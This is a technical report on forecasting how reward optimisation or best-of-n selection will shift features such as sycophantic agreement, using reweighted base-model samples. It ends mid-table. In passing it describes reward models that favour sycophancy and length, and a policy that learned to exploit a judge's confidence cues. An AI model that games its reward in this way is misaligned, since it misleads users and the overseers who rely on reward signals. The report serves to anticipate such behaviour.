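*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides an example of realistic error rates. It used a classifier to mark pairs from different reviewers as similar or not. On a hand-labelled calibration set, the classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, giving a sensitivity of 0.871, a specificity of 0.968 and a J of 0.839. If a feature's true prevalence rose from 30% to 40%, a labeller with these error rates would report a rise from 28.4% to 36.8%. Dividing the measured 8.4-point rise by 0.839 gives the true rise of 10 points.

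Because the calibration set is itself a sample, of 164 labelled cases, the uncertainty in J alone gives the corrected shift a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 11 points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes this uncertainty in its intervals by redrawing the sensitivity and specificity, along with whole papers, in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds. A forecaster can do the same with whole prompts instead of papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a confidence interval for the corrected prevalence and gives a way to build the calibration set that shortens the interval.

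The correction becomes unstable when J is small, and J can change with the model being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.382 for one model and 0.094 for the other, and the interval around the lower value included zero. In one of his comparisons, reusing a calibration across models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. The forecast uses only base-model samples, so it needs only one calibration. Checking it against the trained model requires a second set of hand labels, because training may have changed the responses in ways that affect the judge's accuracy.

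A labeller can also miss a feature altogether. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a transaction agent's conversations. The judge reported no failures in one batch, and the paper argues that a reported rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels. Reading some responses by hand is therefore useful even when the labeller finds nothing.

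A shared bias between labeller and reward is worse than any of this, because it can create a shift where none exists. If errors are related to the reward, the law of total covariance gives

Cov(g, r) = J · Cov(f, r) + E[Cov(g, r | f)].

The added term is the covariance of label and reward among responses with the same true value of f. Suppose 30% of responses agree with the user's false belief, half of all responses have a warm tone, and tone is unrelated to agreement. The reward is 1 for a warm response and 0 otherwise, so its true covariance with agreement is zero. The labeller correctly labels every response that agrees, but it also labels 20% of the warm responses that disagree as agreeing. It therefore labels 44% of warm responses and 30% of the rest as agreeing. The measured covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.035, so the first-order forecast at β = 1 is that agreement will rise by 3.5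 percentage points, although its true rate will not change.

This labeller would look good on a calibration set, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.9. Dividing by J would increase the false forecast to 3.9 points. Training might seem to confirm the forecast, because the trained model would write more warm responses and the labeller would wrongly mark some of them. Comparing rewards within the calibration set reveals the problem. The responses that the labeller wrongly marked score much higher than those it rightly left unmarked, when the two groups should score about the same.

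Such overlap is plausible. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found persistent biases on length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, along with a bias towards the styles of particular models. A language model used as a labeller could have the same weaknesses, although it is unclear how often this happens. The risk is most obvious when the reward comes from a similar judge. Reflection abandoned a reward with five levels of confidence and correctness because its judge inferred confidence from wording and the policy learned to exploit this. A labeller that inferred confidence from the same wording would have made the same mistakes.

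### Listing features or searching for them

A short list of features written in advance is easy to test, and each feature can be defined carefully, but the list will not include unexpected ones, such as goblins. The alternative is to search the scored samples for features that tend to accompany a high reward.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find features in human preference data by training a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the text embeddings of paired responses. The autoencoder represents each input with a few active features out of a larger set, and a language model then describes each feature in words. On average these features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, so they missed a good part of what people responded to. *UNMASK* (2026) scans a preference benchmark without a preset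 list of biases and recovers known biases towards length, formatting and apologetic refusals.

A search can only find features that vary across the samples. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward, then asked a language model to propose features from responses and their rewards. The model found the planted feature most reliably when a moderate share of responses had it, though there were only ten trials per condition. The factor p(1 − p), where p is that share, limits the first-order effect in the same way, so if a search misses a feature because it is too rare or too common, a weak tilt would also hardly change how often it appears.

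Searching many features also produces false positives. Suppose a scan tests 400 features at the 5% level, and only 20 of them really covary with the reward. A test that detects 80% of real effects will find 16 of the 20 on average. It will also flag 380 × 0.05 = 19 of the others, so more than half of the 35 flagged features will be false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/400 = 0.000125. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but misses more of the weaker real effects.

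Testing the 35 finds again on fresh prompts and samples removes most of the false ones. At the 5% level, about one false find should survive, along with 13 of the 16 real ones. The estimate of each effect's size should also come from the fresh samples, because features passed the first test partly by luck and their first estimates tend to be too large.

Wang and colleagues used both safeguards. They filtered candidate features on held-out data with a Bonferroni correction, committed to the 17 that remained, and tested those on unseen prompts at a stricter threshold. This test confirmed the reward model's preference for 13 of them. For 10, a second test also confirmed that an LLM judge, used as a proxy for human opinion, disliked the feature. Murray and colleagues, who search for prompts that trigger unwanted behaviour, reworded each prompt they found 20 times and sampled 100 responses to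 every version. Because they selected these prompts for causing failures, their failure rates do not estimate how common the behaviour is on training prompts.

A forecast needs the raw covariance between a feature and the reward, which usually has to be calculated separately after these searches. Wang and colleagues measure how the reward changes when a rewriter adds a feature and leaves the rest of the response alone, and Movva and colleagues control for length. Both methods try to isolate the feature's own contribution. One confirmed finding was that Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher rewards to responses with three spaces between words. Wang and colleagues caution that a model may never learn some rewarded features, because text with them can be very far from anything it would write.

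### Recording the forecast

The forecaster should write the forecast down before training starts, because afterwards it is too easy to adjust the labeller's instructions, the subset of prompts or the assumed β until the forecast fits. Wang and colleagues set a useful example by committing to 17 candidates, although they were testing a reward model's preferences and not the outcome of a training run.

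The record should include the checkpoint, prompts, sampling settings and reward version, along with the exact definition of each feature and the labeller's estimated J for it. It should also include each feature's current prevalence, the forecast and an interval. For example, agreement with false beliefs might be at 30% now and forecast to rise by 5 percentage points at β = 0.5 and by 10 at β = 1, with an interval for each.

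The forecaster should record the range of β over which they trust the result, because training may optimise more or less strongly than planned, and a forecast that covers every β cannot fail. Shapira and colleagues evaluate their exponential gap on a grid of β from 1 to 100, which can show whether the direction reverses as optimisation gets stronger.

If the developer changes the reward because of the forecast, the old forecast no longer applies. The samples and labels remain valid, so the developer only has to redo the scoring. A new checkpoint or prompt set requires new samples.

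### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Wrong checkpoint, prompts or temperature | Mean reward and length differ from those in the first batch of training |
| Length limit too low | Many responses have exactly the maximum length and stop mid-sentence |
| Part of the reward left out | Rescoring responses from the training log gives different rewards |
| Labeller misses the feature | Reading unmarked responses by hand turns up clear cases |
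| Labeller shares a bias with the reward | Wrongly marked responses score higher than correctly unmarked ones |
| Old calibration reused after training | Hand labels on the trained model's responses give a different J |
| Search results accepted without a second test | Effects shrink or change sign on fresh prompts |

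## Forecasting stronger optimisation by reweighting the samples

A forecaster needs the linear formula only when they have just a covariance. If they have the scored samples, they can apply the tilt to them directly. A weighted average of the feature over the samples, with weights proportional to exp(βr), estimates the feature's mean under the tilted distribution. This method is called importance sampling. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so the forecaster doesn't need to know Z.

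### The procedure

For N responses to one prompt, with rewards rᵢ and feature values fᵢ, the forecast is

estimate of E_β[f] = Σ fᵢ · exp(βrᵢ) / Σ exp(βrᵢ).

The full calculation has five steps.

1. Draw N responses to each of M prompts from the base model, and record each response's reward and feature value.
2. Within each prompt, subtract the highest reward from all the rewards, multiply by β and exponentiate.
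3. Divide each prompt's weights by their sum.
4. Multiply each feature value by its weight and add up the products. This is the forecast for the prompt.
5. Average the forecasts over the prompts, and subtract the unweighted average of the feature to get the shift.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, give the same method for a single prompt. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also average over prompts, and use the result to estimate how a policy would score on a trusted "gold" reward. The gold reward is what this report calls the feature.

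The constant Z is unknown, but it can be estimated from the samples. The numerator estimates N · E₀[f · exp(βr)] and the denominator estimates N · Z, so their ratio estimates E_β[f].

Subtracting the highest reward prevents numerical failures and leaves the ratio unchanged, because it multiplies both sums by the same factor. Without it, a reward of 12 at β = 10 gives a weight of exp(120), which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. If all the rewards are near −12, every weight rounds to zero and the forecast becomes 0/0. After the subtraction, the largest weight is exactly 1, and any weight that still rounds to zero was too small to matter. The subtraction should use each prompt's own maximum, because a maximum taken over all prompts could still round every weight on a low-scoring prompt to zero.

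*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) takes the same factor out of Z for a theoretical purpose. The remainder depends on the gaps between the top reward and the lower ones, which determine how fast the tilted distribution concentrates on the best response as β grows. For example, if the second-best response scores 0.2 less than the best, its relative weight is exp(−0.2β), or 0.14 at β = 10.

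The procedure does not require token probabilities, so it works even on a model that a developer can only sample from. It accounts for a response's base-model probability through how often that response appears in the sample, so a forecaster should keep duplicates.

Reweighting samples from a distribution other than the base model's requires token probabilities. *BRAIN* (Pandey, Nandwani et al., 2024) gives the general weight, which is exp(βr) times the response's probability under the base model, divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. The two probabilities cancel only when the distributions are the same. This correction can be very noisy for long responses. If the two models' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the weight of a 500-token response changes by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. It is usually better to draw new samples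 from the right checkpoint at the right temperature.

The weights must also add up to one within each prompt. In the earlier example of two prompts where the feature always lowers the reward by one point, the correct forecast at β = 0.5 is a fall in the feature's frequency from 50% to 42%. Normalising over both prompts together would instead forecast a rise to 58%, because about 77% of the weight would go to the prompt with higher rewards, where the feature is more common.

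### The eight responses again

The table shows the normalised weights for the eight responses to the user with a false belief.

| Reward | Agrees with the user | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.006 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.046 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.113 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.279 |
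| 0.9 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.508 |

The weights of the three agreeing responses add up to a prevalence of 0.486 at β = 1, the same as before, and 0.635 at β = 3. The linear formula gives 0.50 and 0.75. The weighted forecast always stays between 0 and 1 because it is an average of 0s and 1s.

At β = 3, one response has just over half of the weight. If the labeller had wrongly marked it as disagreeing, the forecast would be 12.7% instead of 63.5%. The effective sample size measures how concentrated the weights are.

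### The bias from small samples

The two forecasts are exact if the base model can write only these eight responses. In practice, the N responses are a random sample, so the forecast is noisy. It is also biased, because it is a ratio of two random quantities, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

With N = 1, the only response gets a weight of 1 whatever its reward, so the average forecast is the base model's prevalence at every β. With a few more responses, the forecast moves part of the way towards the prevalence under stronger optimisation. A response with a very high reward also increases the sum by which its own weight is divided, which limits how much it can raise the average forecast. Samples without such a response don't make up the difference.

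To find the size of the bias, write w for exp(βr) and expand the ratio to second order in the deviations of its numerator and denominator from their means. The result is

bias ≈ −(1/N) · E₀[w² · (f − E_β[f])] / Z².

Squaring a weight gives exp(2βr), which is the weight for a tilt twice as strong. The formula therefore simplifies to

bias ≈ −(κ/N) · (E_2β[f] − E_β[f]), where κ = E₀[w²] / Z².

The bias is proportional to how much further the feature would move if β doubled. If doubling it would raise the feature further, the forecast is too low. The factor κ is 1 when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven.

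The next table gives the average forecast for samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the eight responses. The figures for N = 1 and N = 2 are exact, and those for larger samples come from the approximation.

| Samples per prompt | Average forecast at β = 1 | Average forecast at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.466 |
| 8 | 0.472 | 0.59 |
| 32 | 0.482 | 0.623 |
| 128 | 0.485 | 0.632 |
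| True value | 0.486 | 0.635 |

With two samples per prompt, the average forecast rise is less than half of the true rise at β = 1 and about a third of it at β = 3.

With many samples, this bias is usually much smaller than the noise in a single prompt's forecast. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a physics paper that uses the same estimator, notes that with N samples the bias shrinks as 1/N and the standard deviation only as 1/√N. But averaging forecasts over M prompts divides the noise by √M without reducing the bias, because each prompt's forecast is off in the same direction.

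Suppose we have 10,000 prompts like the one in the example, with eight responses each, and β = 1. The standard variance formula, which *Large Language Bayes* (2025) sets out, gives a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The forecast would be about 47.2%, with a 95% interval from 46.8% to 47.6%, well below the true value of 48.6%. Adding more prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The remedy is to sample more responses per prompt or apply a correction.

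*BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) quotes an upper limit of 12κ/N on the size of the bias for any feature between −1 and 1. For eight samples at β = 1, this limit is about 2, while the actual bias is 0.014. The limit confirms how the bias depends on κ and N, but it is far too loose to use for correcting a forecast.

One can estimate the bias from the samples by computing the forecasts at β and 2β and substituting them, along with the sample value of κ, into the formula. Subtracting this estimate works well when the tilt is moderate. When the tilt is strong, the correction is most needed, but the same top response dominates both forecasts, so they are nearly equal and the estimated bias is close to zero.

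Cardoso and colleagues propose a method that reuses the same samples. It pools one response with several others and computes the weighted average of the feature over that pool. It then picks one response from the pool, with probability proportional to its weight, and carries it into a new pool. After enough rounds, the carried response nearly follows the tilted distribution. They prove that if it followed that distribution exactly, the weighted average over its pool would be unbiased. The bias falls exponentially with the number of early rounds discarded. Discarding rounds also increases the variance, which they reduce by shuffling the samples and repeating the process. The guarantee assumes that the weights have an upper limit, so it is of little help if the base model's best responses are too rare to appear in the sample.

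### Choosing β

If the training objective has an explicit KL penalty, its coefficient fixes β. Many plans don't specify β directly. A developer may intend to stop at a certain KL divergence from the base model, or expect to reach a certain mean reward, and the forecaster then has to find the corresponding β.

The samples serve for every β, so one can trace the whole curve at almost no cost. The mean reward comes from the same weighted average, with r in place of f. For the KL divergence, the logarithm of π_β/π0 is βr − log Z, and averaging it over the tilted distribution gives

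KL(π_β ‖ π0) = β · E_β[r] − log Z.

The sample estimate replaces E_β[r] with the weighted mean reward and Z with the unweighted mean of exp(βr). In the example at β = 1, these are 0.354 and 1.208, so the KL divergence is 0.354 − ln 1.208 = 0.354 − 0.189 = 0.165 nats. If the rewards have been shifted, both terms must use the shifted values. Subtracting 0.9 from every reward gives −0.546 + 0.711, which is still 0.165.

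| β | Prevalence | Mean reward | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.354 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 1.020 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.873 | 1.676 |

The mean reward and the KL divergence both increase with β unless every reward is the same, so bisection can find the β that matches a target. Here, a planned KL of 0.5 nats corresponds to β = 2.06 and a forecast of 57.4%. The target must be the KL over the whole response, so if a training log reports KL per token, the forecaster must first sum it over the response's tokens.

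Earlier work also fixed a mean and solved for the strength of the tilt. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) specifies a target such as "half of all texts mention a female character" and looks for the distribution that meets it with the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model. The tilted distribution likewise has the smallest KL divergence for its mean reward, so varying β traces the best possible trade-off between mean reward and KL, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino note.

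A real training run will usually earn less reward at a given KL than this trade-off allows, so matching its KL and matching its reward can give different forecasts. Suppose a run ends at a KL of 1.02 nats but a mean reward of only 0.571. Matching the KL gives β = 4 and a forecast of 68.7%, while matching the reward gives β = 2 and a forecast of 57.0%. Matching the reward probably gives the better estimate of the effect of selection by the reward, because some of the KL came from changes that did not raise the reward. Those changes may also have altered the feature, and neither forecast accounts for that.

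### The log N ceiling

Matching to a KL target fails when the target is too large for the sample. The estimated KL is the divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights of 1/N, where N is the number of responses per prompt. It is largest when one response has all the weight, and then equals log N. The limit is therefore 2.08 nats for 8 responses per prompt, 4.16 for 64, and 6.91 for 1,000. Using more prompts does not raise this limit, because the estimate is an average over prompts and each prompt's KL is at most log N.

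The true tilted distribution has no such limit. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its KL divergence is β²/2, which is 8 nats at β = 4. Reweighted samples need at least exp(8), or 2,981, responses per prompt to reach that divergence. A good estimate needs far more, because with only that many, a single response would carry all the weight and its feature value would be the forecast for the prompt.

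When β is too large for the sample to support, the forecast curve flattens, and someone looking only at the curve could easily mistake this for the feature levelling off. The estimated KL should therefore always be compared with log N, its maximum possible value. The estimate also tends to be too low well before it reaches that maximum. For a weak tilt it is on average (N − 1)/N of the true value, so with few samples the β that matches a given KL comes out too high, which partly offsets the downward bias in the forecast.

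Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, can reach responses that independent sampling would rarely find. It cuts the current response at a random point and uses the base model to rewrite the rest. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on β times the change in reward and on the ratio of the two responses' lengths. Repeating this produces a chain of responses that eventually follows the tilted distribution, again without requiring token probabilities. A forecaster could average the feature over the chain, although successive responses share text and so carry less information than independent ones.

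Faria and Smith's experiments give some indirect evidence of how much this matters. They compared QAlign with a weighted vote, which chooses an answer by weighting independent samples by exp(βr). Both methods targeted the same distribution, with a tilt strength of 2 and 1,024 responses per question. QAlign averaged 67.1% over five benchmarks and the weighted vote 59.2%. The size of this gap can't be used to estimate forecast error, because about two-thirds of it came from one instruction-following benchmark and the scores measure the quality of chosen answers rather than the error in an average. Their explanation, that weighted samples give a poor approximation when the base model seldom produces high-reward responses, also applies to forecasts.

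### One β, or one KL budget per prompt

A KL penalty with a single coefficient implies the same β for all prompts. The model's output distribution then shifts a lot on prompts where rewards vary widely and hardly at all on prompts where they are nearly equal. Some methods instead choose a separate β for each prompt so that the distribution shifts equally far on all of them.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, take this approach when they train a model on a single scientific or engineering problem while the model is trying to solve it. They found it hard to set one β that worked across tasks. A large β early in training caused instability, and a small β later gave almost no training signal because the remaining improvements were so small. Their method therefore adjusts β for each starting solution. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*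 (2026) states the rule, which is to choose the β at which the weights have a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights. Keeping half of the responses and discarding the rest would give the same divergence.

The choice can change a forecast noticeably. Suppose the eight responses belong to one prompt, and a second prompt is identical except that its rewards are a tenth as large. With β = 2 on both, the KL divergences are 0.480 and 0.008 nats, and the average prevalence of agreement rises from 37.5% to 48.5%. If each prompt instead has a budget of 0.244 nats, the average KL is the same, but the forecast is 51.0% on both. To choose between these forecasts, a forecaster needs to know how the training algorithm treats prompts with different reward spreads, as well as the average KL of the planned run.

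A fixed divergence budget cannot always be reached. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* states that a suitable β exists whenever the rewards in a group are not all identical, but this holds only if few responses tie for the highest reward. If k of the N responses share the highest reward, the divergence cannot exceed log(N/k). With a pass-or-fail reward, no finite β reaches log 2 once half of the responses pass. A fixed budget also amplifies noise on prompts where the differences in reward are tiny and meaningless, because β grows until even those differences produce the required divergence.

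### The same weights in training and sampling

Researchers also use these weights to train models, which gives some evidence about how the weights behave. Pandey and colleagues train a model to imitate the tilted distribution by raising the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its weight. On its own, this rule raises the probability of bad responses too, because every weight is positive. They therefore subtract a second set of normalised weights based on the current policy. These all equal 1/N at the start of training, so each response's net weight is then its normalised weight minus 1/N. Multiplying each response's feature value by this net weight and summing the results gives the forecast of the feature's shift.

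With the subtraction, the trained model's responses on a summarisation task beat the reference answers 95.2% of the time according to the training reward, compared with 61.1% without it. Gains levelled off at eight responses per prompt, but this doesn't show that eight are enough for a forecast. Pandey and colleagues prove that their training objective has its minimum at the tilted distribution despite the bias in the weights, and their algorithm keeps drawing new samples from the improving policy. A forecast made once from base-model samples has no later rounds that could correct its errors.

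Strong weighting can also cause problems in training. *CURIO* (2026), which trains on weights of this form to search for new solutions, warns that a larger β may reduce exploration of promising directions that currently score poorly. In *Mean Flow Policy Optimization*, Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026) use exponential weights to train controllers for simulated robots. Training failed when they drew all the samples from the current policy, and they attribute this to the policy producing too few high-value actions early on. Adding samples from another distribution solved the problem, but doing so with a language model would again require token probabilities.

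We can also use the weights to select a single response instead of averaging over all of them. Soft best-of-n, which Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino build on, draws n responses and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βr). The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the resulting policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The probability that soft best-of-n returns a response with the feature equals the total weight on responses with the feature, averaged over random sets of n responses. This is also the average forecast from n responses per prompt. A forecast from eight responses per prompt is therefore an unbiased forecast of soft best-of-8, though it is biased for the tilted distribution. As β increases, soft best-of-8 approaches ordinary best-of-8.

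## Forecasting best-of-n selection

Since best-of-n selection involves no training, a forecast of its effect can go wrong only through the samples, the rewards or the feature labels.

### The exact reweighting

The reward quantile U of a response y is the probability that a new base-model response to the same prompt gets a reward no higher than y's. If no two responses tie, the quantile of a random base-model response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

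The best of n responses has a quantile of u or less only if all n of them do. The draws are independent, so this has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of n·u^(n−1), whereas a single draw has a density of 1 everywhere. Best-of-n therefore multiplies each response's probability by

n · U^(n−1).

At n = 4, the multiplier is 4 for the best response, 0.5 for the median one and 0.004 for one at the 10th percentile. Selection makes responses above the 63rd percentile more likely and the rest less likely.

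The average of U^(n−1) under the base model is 1/n. Subtracting E₀[f] from E₀[f · n · U^(n−1)] then gives

shift in f = n · Cov(f, U^(n−1)),

which Shapira and colleagues prove for any bounded feature. The multiplier never exceeds n, so best-of-4 cannot raise a feature's prevalence from 1% to more than 4%.

### Small n

For n = 2 the shift is 2 · Cov(f, U). With a yes-or-no feature, this becomes

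shift in prevalence = p(1 − p) · (2A − 1),

where A is the probability that a random response with the feature outscores a random response without it. Selection between two responses can change the prevalence only when exactly one of them has the feature, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The response with the feature then wins with probability A, compared with 1/2 if the choice were random. If p = 0.3 and A = 0.6, the prevalence rises to 34.2%.

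The multiplier also makes sense when n is not a whole number, which allows a first-order formula like the one for a weak tilt. Since n · U^(n−1) equals n · exp((n − 1) · log U), best-of-n is an exponential tilt with log U as the reward and n − 1 as the tilt strength. For n close to 1,

shift in f ≈ (n − 1) · Cov(f, log U).

This approximation can already be poor at n = 2. Suppose a feature appears in exactly the top 10% of responses by reward. Best-of-2 raises its prevalence to 19.0%, and the approximation gives 19.5%. But if the feature appears in exactly the bottom 10%, its prevalence falls to 1%, while the approximation gives −13% because log U is very negative for the worst responses. The exact formula uses the same data, so the first-order version is useful mainly for comparing best-of-n with the tilt.

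### When rewards tie

The proof by Shapira and colleagues assumes that one of the n responses always has a strictly higher reward than the rest. Many rewards break this assumption, including any pass-or-fail verifier. Let F be the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than a given reward level, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n responses is at that level with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. Beirami and colleagues use this expression for the probability of a single response, having assumed that every reward is unique. If several responses share the level and the selection breaks ties at random, each of them has its base probability multiplied by

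(Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻).

Ignoring ties can give an impossible forecast. In the earlier example of numbered steps, half of the answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones have numbered steps. Best-of-4 returns a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so the share with numbered steps rises from 45% to 58.1%. The formula for untied rewards gives 71.3%, but selecting on correctness cannot raise the share above 60%, the rate among correct answers.

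The tie-breaking rule matters too. Keeping the first of the tied responses has the same effect as choosing one at random, but keeping the shortest would also select for brevity, which the forecast would have to include.

### Reusing the stored samples

The simplest way to estimate the effect of best-of-n on a feature is to run it many times and average the feature over the selected responses. Each run uses n responses and gives no estimate for other values of n. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) derives a more efficient estimator in an appendix, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains it.

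Suppose a forecaster has N stored responses to a prompt, with N at least n. Every subset of n responses is a possible run of best-of-n, so the forecaster can average over all C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There is no need to list them. After sorting the responses from lowest reward to highest, the response in position i is the best of a subset only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. That is true of C(i − 1, n − 1) subsets, so

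weight of the i-th response = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

To get the forecast, multiply each feature value by its weight, sum the results for each prompt, and average over prompts. Of the eight responses to the user with a false belief, the three that agree rank third, sixth and eighth from the bottom. There are 70 subsets of size n = 4. The third from the bottom never wins, because only two responses rank below it. The sixth wins in 10 subsets and the eighth in 35, so the forecast for this prompt is 45/70, or 64.3%.

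| n | Subsets | Subsets in which an agreeing response wins | Forecast prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 28 | 14 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 70 | 45 | 0.643 |
| 6 | 28 | 22 | 0.786 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

Unlike the self-normalised estimate for the tilt, this estimator is unbiased for every n up to N, because each subset is a fair run of best-of-n. It can still be very noisy. At n = 8 only one subset remains, so the forecast for this prompt is the top response's feature value.

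The 64.3% estimate comes from treating the eight responses as a sample from a much larger set. If they were everything the base model could write, the exact prevalence under best-of-4 would be 59.4%, because the four draws could include the same response more than once. Drawing with replacement from a stored sample wrongly treats it as everything the model could write. Repeats reduce the number of different candidates, so the estimate is too close to the base model's prevalence.

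If rewards tie, each tied response should get the average weight of the positions the tied group occupies. With a pass-or-fail reward, the total weight of the passing responses then equals the standard estimate of pass@n, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds. The binomial coefficients overflow when N is large, so it is easier to start from the top response, whose weight is n/N, and work down. The weight in position i − 1 is the weight in position i times (i − n)/(i − 1).

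In *WebGPT*, the feature is itself a reward. One reward model selects the answer, and a second, trained on separate data, scores it. Nakano and colleagues used a second model because they wanted to predict how people would rate the selected answers, and a separate model is less likely to share the first one's errors. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the estimator on a larger scale, using 12,500 stored responses to each of 1,000 prompts to trace both the reward being optimised and a "gold" reward as n increases.

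### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is the average of log(n · U^(n−1)) over the selected responses. The average of log U over those responses is −1/n, so if there are no ties

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64. For large n, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 responses per prompt to reach 10 nats, so at practical values of n it usually applies only modest optimisation.

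Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n selection and the base model, although many papers quote it as exact. In their counterexample, the base model has two equally likely responses, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.01 nats for n = 64 and δ of one in a million.

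This guarantee also assumes that every reward is unique. Suppose a verifier passes half of a model's answers. Random tie-breaking treats all passing answers alike, so the KL divergence stays below 0.69 nats even if the model never writes the same answer twice. At n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats. When a reward has only a few levels, a forecaster should calculate the KL divergence from each level's share before and after selection.

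### When best-of-n resembles the exponential tilt

Best-of-n can serve as a low-compute preview of KL-regularised training only if the two reweight responses in similar ways. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling or exponentiating them doesn't change which response it selects. Without ties, it also shifts the distribution equally far on every prompt, however narrow the range of rewards. In this respect it is closer to a fixed KL budget per prompt than to a single β across all prompts.

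The two distributions are identical when exp(βr)/Z equals n · U^(n−1) for every response. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* compares these two expressions to establish when they are equal.

Under the condition in that 2026 paper, the reward function must satisfy βr = (n − 1) · log U + constant. This holds if rewards have a maximum and fall short of it by exponentially distributed amounts. If the average shortfall is s, best-of-n is exactly the tilt with β = (n − 1)/s.

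For other rewards, one can measure how far apart the two are. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution as

KL(best-of-n ‖ π0) + log Z − β · (mean reward under best-of-n).

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero shows that the closest tilt has the same mean reward as best-of-n. At that β, the expression equals the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model minus that of the tilt. By Pinsker's inequality, the two forecasts for a yes-or-no feature differ by at most the square root of half this amount.

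Suppose again that the eight responses are everything the base model can write. Best-of-4 has a mean reward of 0.629, which the tilt matches at β = 2.40. The two distributions are only 0.017 nats apart, and agreement is almost equally common in both, at 59.4% for best-of-4 and 59.7% for the tilt.

They can differ greatly when one group of responses has a few extreme rewards. In the next example, 20% of responses have a feature. Most of these score slightly below the others, but a tenth of them score 15. The tilt has β = 0.11, which gives it the same mean reward as best-of-4.

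| Responses | Reward | Base model | Best-of-4 | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature, typical | 0 | 18% | 0.1% | 15.3% |
| Without the feature | 1 | 80% | 92.1% | 75.9% |
| With the feature, rare | 15 | 2% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Total with the feature | | 20% | 7.9% | 24.1% |

Best-of-4 makes the feature much less common, while the tilt makes it more common. Both increase the share of the rare responses by similar amounts, so the difference comes mostly from the typical responses with the feature. These typical responses rank last, so best-of-4 almost never returns one. At β = 0.11, a one-point difference in reward changes relative probability by only 12%, so under the tilt they keep most of their share.

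If the rare responses scored 2 instead of 15, best-of-4 would give the same result, but the tilt with the same mean reward would forecast a fall to 14.9%. Whether best-of-n makes the feature more or less common can also depend on n. With these rewards, the feature becomes less common for every n from 2 to 11 and more common from n = 12, when the rare responses appear often enough to outweigh the loss of the typical ones.

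### Matching n to β

Faria and Smith derive an approximate tilt strength for each n, on what they call strong assumptions. They treat the rewards on a prompt as a mixture of normal distributions, which they report seeing in their data. When there is a single normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their formula becomes

β ≈ [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))] / σ.

The table compares this with the β that matches the mean reward, for σ = 1.

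| n | β from the formula | β with the same mean reward | KL of best-of-n | KL of the tilt with the same mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
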